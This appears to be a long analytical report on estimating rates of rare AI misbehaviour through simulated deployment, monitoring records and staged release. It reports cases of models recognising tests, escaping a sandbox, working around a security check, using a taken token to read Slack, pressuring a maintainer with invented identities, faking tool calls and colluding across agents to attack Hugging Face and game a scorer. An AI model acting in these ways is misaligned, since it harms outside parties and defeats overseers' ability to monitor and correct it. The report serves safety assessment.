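The simulation was also good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the three releases, 13 rates of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%), while the Challenging Prompts got 7 right (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they had produced no failures in either model and so gave no prediction. The gap is smaller when small changes are included, with the simulation right on 20 of 27 and the Challenging Prompts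 on 16.

The simulation predicted the rates themselves more accurately than estimates from the Challenging Prompts for six of nine kinds of harmful content. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Williams and colleagues say the result is not confirmatory because they corrected the data after seeing the outcome. With the original forecasts, made before the release, the difference was not significant (p = 0.13).

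For GPT-5.4, nine forecasts were wrong by a factor of more than 1.5, and all nine were too low. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates when deciding whether to release a model. In hindsight, multiplying every forecast by four would have made 19 of the 20 at least as high as the actual rates. The exception, calculator hacking, would have needed a factor of 21.

The same graders produced both the forecasts and the later counts. If a grader misses half of all lies about tools, it does so both before and after release, and the forecast can match the later count exactly while both are half the true rate. The comparison therefore tests whether the simulation resembles real use, but not whether the graders detect the failures.

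### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any gap between the failure rate in that replay and the actual rate had to come from the simulation. They then compared that replay with the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations to show the effect of the change in how people used the model.

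The largest errors came more from the simulation than from the traffic. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the real product, and they have since fixed this. The fix is promising, but it has not yet been shown to work on forecasts for new models.

The effect of traffic may not stay small either. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show what would happen after a large jump in what a model can do. Old conversations also contain only the attacks that people tried on the old model.

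Rates also changed while a model was in service. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one release than it did from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to the standing instructions may explain part of the variation within a release. The rule of three assumes a fixed failure rate, so a bound that was correct in the week of the test may be too low a month later.

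### How often models recognise a test

The study also measured whether GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. The researchers used three measures:

| | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions being tested for alignment | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
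| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Scheming means covertly working against the developer or user, and reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. In each of the study's six groups of traditional tests, the model classified 98.9% to 100% of the records as tests.

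For the first column, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete record and judged whether it came from a test. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. This measures whether the model can recognise a test. The other two columns come closer to measuring whether it was thinking about a test while it worked, but they count only what it writes in its reasoning. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, researchers who examined the internals of Anthropic's Mythos found it recognising tests and changing its behaviour without any sign of this in its reasoning.

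There is experimental evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour becomes more common when researchers suppress a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they increase it. Marius Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He also describes a training run in which the awareness rate rose from 2% to 20.6%.

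Clean episodes provide no information about real use if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. If that applies to 99% of 1,000 clean episodes, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 26%. If it applies only to the 27% where the model's reasoning mentions a test, the bound is 0.4%. The figures for GPT-5.2 can't show which case is closer to the truth.

Simulated use mostly avoids this problem. The model took about one in 20 conversations for a test, in both simulated and real use, so the simulated mix of conversations it does and doesn't take for tests is about right without correction. The rate was slightly lower in simulation, which may be because simulations lack accidents such as tool errors and unexpected file changes. A comment under the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models mention being tested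 when these accidents happen.

### Coding agents with simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its actions depend on files, programs and network services that have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses.

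The study used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent, and included only tasks whose code could be fully restored. The simulator could consult the original record, run commands on the code as it stood at the time, look up past tool replies and read from network services. To test the simulator's realism, the study showed a judge model a real and a simulated ending of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

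When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the original records. This shows the simulation can reproduce known behaviour, which is easier than predicting how a new model will behave. For GPT-5.5, the study forecasts rates but does not report any from actual use.

OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one of the flagged Astra runs, a user had asked the model to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

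A gap this large between two models on the same tasks would rarely arise by chance. The monitor flagged neither model at its highest level, which is for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of such behaviour at about one in 18,000 tasks of this kind, assuming the monitor would catch every case and the tasks are independent.

Astra may also have recognised the simulation more often. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. OpenAI cautions that several models produced the original records, and it prefers the realism test, in which the judge chose Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time. Astra kept its advantage when the tasks where either model showed awareness were left out, but this could exclude only awareness that the models had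 written down. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, which the monitor uses to judge each run.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot repeat the ChatGPT study because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The conversations came from WildChat, the collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

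In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to separate common misbehaviour from rare, but not to decide whether a particular rate is acceptable. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work.

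Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of the models had appeared in an earlier comparison using Petri, Anthropic's tool for creating artificial test conversations, and the two rankings of those models were almost the same. Petri tests for serious misbehaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight, so the agreement might mean that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency to misbehave. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that common, minor faults may account for much of a model's Petri score, in which case the agreement provides little evidence about rare failures. The comparison also lacks actual rates for the other companies' models, which an outside researcher would need to check the forecasts.

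### Rare and late failures

The researchers also registered a prediction about unknown kinds of misbehaviour. They expected that no new kind would occur in GPT-5.4's real traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and the audit after release found none. They assumed that this audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. For a 95% chance of ten appearances, the expected number has to be 15.7. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and divided the 5% risk of error among them, which raises the expected number to 20. The threshold is therefore

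20/700,000 = 0.0029%,

or one in 35,000. The rule of three would give one in 233,000 for the same sample, but it assumes that a single case is enough for the audit to notice. A new kind of misbehaviour just below the threshold could occur about 29,000 times in a billion conversations.

The evidence that the audit works this well is limited. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later showed that an audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. But it was the only new kind of failure they knew of in that period, and it was fairly common.

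OpenAI says its experiments could not measure rates of known kinds of misbehaviour below one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. For failures this rare, they suggest a form of importance sampling that favours riskier conversations.

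The main study regenerated only one response per conversation, so it could miss failures that develop over a long episode. Preliminary trials with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That is unsurprising for misbehaviour that a grader can recognise in a single response, but it is weak evidence about failures that take hours to develop.

The Codex replays cover more, since an agent's final turn can include many tool calls, but everything before that turn still comes from the original record. Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, and in a replay the new model starts from another model's errors instead of its own. If the new model would have made a harmful mistake in the second hour of a 20-hour job, a replay of the twentieth hour cannot show the consequences.

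In an account of its work on long-running models, OpenAI writes that an evaluation should reflect the length of real tasks as well as their mix. For a 20-hour job, the new model would have to do all 20 hours of work with simulated tools. Small errors in the simulated replies could build up, so the longest forecasts might be the least realistic.

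## Failures and monitoring records from agents in use

Episodes from real use have the length and variety of actual work, so testers don't have to simulate either. But calculating a failure rate requires both the number of failures and the total number of episodes, and the records that developers and testers published in 2026 often lack one of these.

### No severe alerts in tens of millions of episodes

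In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its employees use. A second model reads the record of each agent's work, including its reasoning, and rates any misbehaviour by severity. IT Brief UK reports that the system had covered tens of millions of these records in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and none triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

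If we cautiously take "tens of millions" as 10 million independent episodes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the rate of such behaviour. This bound is about 180 times lower than the one in 18,000 from OpenAI's replay of coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra.

The bound assumes that the monitor recognises every case. If it recognises only 10% of them, the bound rises to 3 in a million. If it misses well-hidden scheming every time, there is no bound. OpenAI's evidence on this is that the monitor flagged everything employees had separately reported, as well as cases they had not reported.

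Biologists use a similar comparison to count animals. They mark the animals from one catch, and the share of marked animals in a second catch shows how much of the population the first one covered. The share of employee reports that the monitor had already flagged would estimate its detection rate if employees came across failures at random, but they probably don't. People notice conspicuous failures, which are also the easiest for a monitor to find, so this check reveals little about scheming that a capable model tries to hide. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this.

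Unmonitored traffic could also contain failures. OpenAI says it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the rest comes mainly from bespoke or local setups. In the extreme case where every unmonitored episode failed, the overall failure rate would be 1 in 1,000, more than 3,000 times the bound.

The moderate alerts are harder to turn into a rate. A thousand alerts would be 1 in 10,000 if there were 10 million episodes, or 1 in 50,000 if there were 50 million. Many of the alerts came from employees who were deliberately provoking the agents. To find the rate in ordinary work, OpenAI would have to remove those tests from both the alerts and the total number of episodes.

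### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that is newer than the agents in the March record and was built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests before deployment had not captured.

In one example, the company had told the model to post its results only on Slack. The model instead got around the restrictions of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and published the results on GitHub, as a benchmark's instructions directed. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem and worked around a security check that had blocked it. It told the user what it was doing.

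The model took about an hour to escape the sandbox, whereas earlier models had given up. A half-hour test would therefore have recorded no escape, although it might have recorded attempts. Attempts are more common than escapes, so a tester who counts attempts needs fewer episodes. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, a test will contain as many attempts as a test 100 times larger would contain escapes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that a model's failure to find a way out is not reassuring if it was looking for one.

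OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole episode and can pause it. The company then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

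OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. The company doesn't give the number of sessions, so we can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from this record. The bound would be 0.3% for 1,000 sessions and 0.003% for 100,000. The replay can't be used to estimate the rate either, because OpenAI chose cases where the model had already failed.

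Public accusations often omit the total number of episodes too. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI has had 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Eighty incidents in 100,000 episodes would be 1 in 1,250, and 80 in 100 million would be about 1 in a million. The count matters for judging whether the company has been careful enough, but without the total it can't be used to forecast failures in the next million episodes.

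### Ten runs out of 122

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the abilities of new models. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise on simulated networks in July 2026, which seven models attempted 122 times in total. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

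AISI reviewed all 122 runs, so both numbers are known. The overall rate was 8.2%. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The breakdown below uses that attribution, and its intervals assume independent runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
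| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The runs were not fully independent, so the uncertainty is larger than the table shows. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online.

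The conditions were also unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. That mistake doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, since some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, so the 8.2% is not a reliable estimate for ordinary customers.

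Tests can make models look worse than they are in use, even without such extreme conditions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a comparison of how models respond to warnings in tests and in real use. Models that often reasoned about how they might be assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests were a better guide to how models ranked than to how often each one respected warnings.

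AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, because general security monitoring picked up unusual outgoing traffic. No one had been watching the runs for misbehaviour. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar cases, and could find that some apparently clean results were failures.

### Failures that spread between agents

Also in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work.

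OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the exercises were impossible by mistake. Agents that got stuck found that they could leave messages for one another in shared software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the exercise's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

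The participation rate depends on which agents are counted. About 58% of the agents on the board took part, as did over 90% of the 533 that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents (an invented figure within "tens of thousands"), the rate was about 2%. None of these figures is the chance that an agent working alone would attack a company. A few agents found the stolen credentials and the way in, and participation among those on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed that the method worked.

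If 30,000 agents each decided independently whether to join an attack, with a 2.3% chance of joining, almost every launch would produce between 640 and 750 attackers. When agents share discoveries, the number may vary from none in one launch to several hundred in the next. The whole launch therefore counts as closer to one episode than to 30,000 in an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

A simple model shows why larger fleets can be more dangerous per agent. Suppose each of N agents has a small chance a of making a discovery that starts an attack, and that a share s of the fleet then joins in. The expected number of attackers is

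[1 − (1 − a)^N] × sN.

When Na is small, this is about asN², so doubling the fleet quadruples the expected number of attackers. The table gives illustrative calculations for a chance of 1 in 100,000 and a share of 2%.

| Agents in the fleet | Chance that an attack starts | Agents that join if it does | Expected attackers | Expected attackers per 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 20 | 0.2 | 2 |
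| 10,000 | 9.5% | 200 | 19 | 19 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 2,000 | 1,264 | 126 |

In this model, the rate per agent rises more than 60-fold between the smallest and the largest fleet, so a bound from a small fleet does not hold for a large one. A developer who tested agents one at a time would probably never see the failure, even after 100,000 episodes, because each agent would have no other agent to recruit.

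The agents could also alter the evidence. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the records contained tool calls that an agent had faked. The fakes they found were small trials meant to deceive the scorer rather than people, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Many of the records were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They found that it was often unreliable, and it was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The count of 700 is therefore approximate.

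### The case for staged release

OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that a developer should start with limited, monitored use and expand it gradually. Engineers have worked out the statistics of this approach for self-driving cars. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose keeping the risk acceptable at each stage of a roll-out and using the safe operation so far to justify expanding it. Their method only has to support a claim about the next stretch of operation, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls a "confidence horizon", rather than prove at the start that the system will be safe for its whole life.

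With the uniform prior from the earlier forecasting calculation, n clean episodes give about a 95% chance that the next n/20 will all be clean. A developer who requires that chance at every stage can therefore expand total use by 5% at a time. Growing from 10,000 episodes to a billion would take 236 such stages.

Small stages reduce the number of failures before the developer stops, but they do not make the first failure less likely. The table shows this for a true failure rate of one in a million, assuming the developer finds every failure but checks only at the end of each stage.

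| Growth in total use per stage | Stages from 10,000 to a billion episodes | Chance that a stage is clean, after a clean record so far (uniform prior) | Average failures before the developer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 236 | 95% | 1.03 |
| Doubling | 17 | 50% | 1.4 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 10% | 4.3 |
| All at once | 1 | 0.001% | 1,000 |

Doubling the release at each stage works nearly as well as growing it by 5% and needs far fewer stages. For failures that a company can tolerate a few times, staged release is far better than releasing everything at once, but this benefit depends on detecting the failures. If the monitor detects only a tenth of them, a developer who stops immediately at the first report will still have had about ten failures on average.

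#### Confidence from before the release

Bishop and his colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which lets the assessor include confidence from before the release. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is practically zero and makes no claim about the other 10%. After n clean episodes, the probability that the next n will also be clean is about 97% in the worst case. The developer could then double the deployment at each stage and be more confident of seeing no failures than the uniform prior allows for growth of 5%. The chance of ever seeing a failure would be at most about 10%.

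The 90% figure still needs a justification. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how wrong an assessment made before operation can be. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) considers a safety argument that claims a risk of 1 in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is really 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it due to the chance that the argument is wrong.

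Operating without mishaps reduces that doubt. After 1,000 missions without a mishap, a risk of 1 in 100 is hardly plausible, and the overall risk falls to about 1.5 in 10 million. But if the argument is wrong, the true risk could also be smaller than 1 in 100, and too small for 1,000 missions to have revealed it. If it could be anything up to 1 in 100, the overall risk after those missions is at worst about 1 in 25,000. That is about 25 times lower than at the start, but still 400 times higher than originally claimed.

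Staged release also requires a developer willing to stop, as OpenAI has done more than once. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as its head of safety systems put it. The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. In the California lawsuit, Bonta accuses OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

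### Objections to staged release

Even the most cautious schedule in the table averages about one failure before the developer stops. That is acceptable if the failure is an embarrassing answer, but not if it kills people or permanently destroys data. Developers can make the early stages safer by restricting what an agent may do, for example by denying it access to live databases. But a million failure-free episodes under that restriction are weak evidence about what the agent will do once it has access.

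An early stage may not be well contained either. Keeping a deployment small limits the harm from cars, because each car can only hit what is near it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed an outside company during a test, which should be the safest stage.

Later stages also expose a model to new conditions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and lists protection against misuse only for the last. Employees using a coding agent seldom try to get it to help with a crime, so a clean internal record is weak evidence of how the model will respond to people who do. Allowing longer episodes also creates new conditions, because the hazard may rise beyond the length of the longest episode seen so far.

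*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) studies this problem for a self-driving car that has operated in winter and will now operate in summer. The assessor has to state a confidence φ that the new conditions are at least as safe as the old:

Pr(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ,

where X_A and X_B are the failure probabilities in the old and new conditions. For illustration, suppose a developer is 95% confident that the internal failure rate is below some limit, and 80% confident that public use is no more dangerous. Adding the two doubts leaves at least 75% confidence that the public rate is below the limit. For a car moving from winter to summer, the assessor can compare the traffic and weather in the two seasons. For a model moving from employees to the public, an 80% confidence would be hard to defend, since some of the new users will be attackers.

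Mowshowitz argues that staged release can work if developers use each stage to find and fix the underlying problem. He writes that a developer who only patches the latest symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". He praises OpenAI for pausing its long-running model and publishing a candid account, but thinks it mainly got better at catching the model's attempts without fixing their cause. He believes the cause was that the model prioritized finishing the task over following its instructions, and that better memory for those instructions would help only somewhat.

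He also suspects that the known failures are a biased sample. The model's escapes were noticed largely because it was trying to deliver finished work, and an escape for some other purpose might go unnoticed. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, similarly calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Staged release is much less useful if more capable models' failures are no longer visible, because the developer would see no problems at each stage and keep expanding the release.

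OpenAI changed the model as well as the monitor. It reports that training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer, and that improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. But it did not publish how often the model attempted forbidden actions before and after the changes, so readers cannot tell whether the motive weakened. If the attempts are just as frequent, safety depends on the monitor, and a later model that makes ten times as many attempts would cause ten times the harm at the same detection rate.

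Events in the days before the Hugging Face attack support Mowshowitz's point about patches. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the shared software they were already using to exchange messages. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the vulnerability that had given agents administrator access, and erased the old messages by switching to a fresh copy of the software. It restarted the experiments on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages in the same software.
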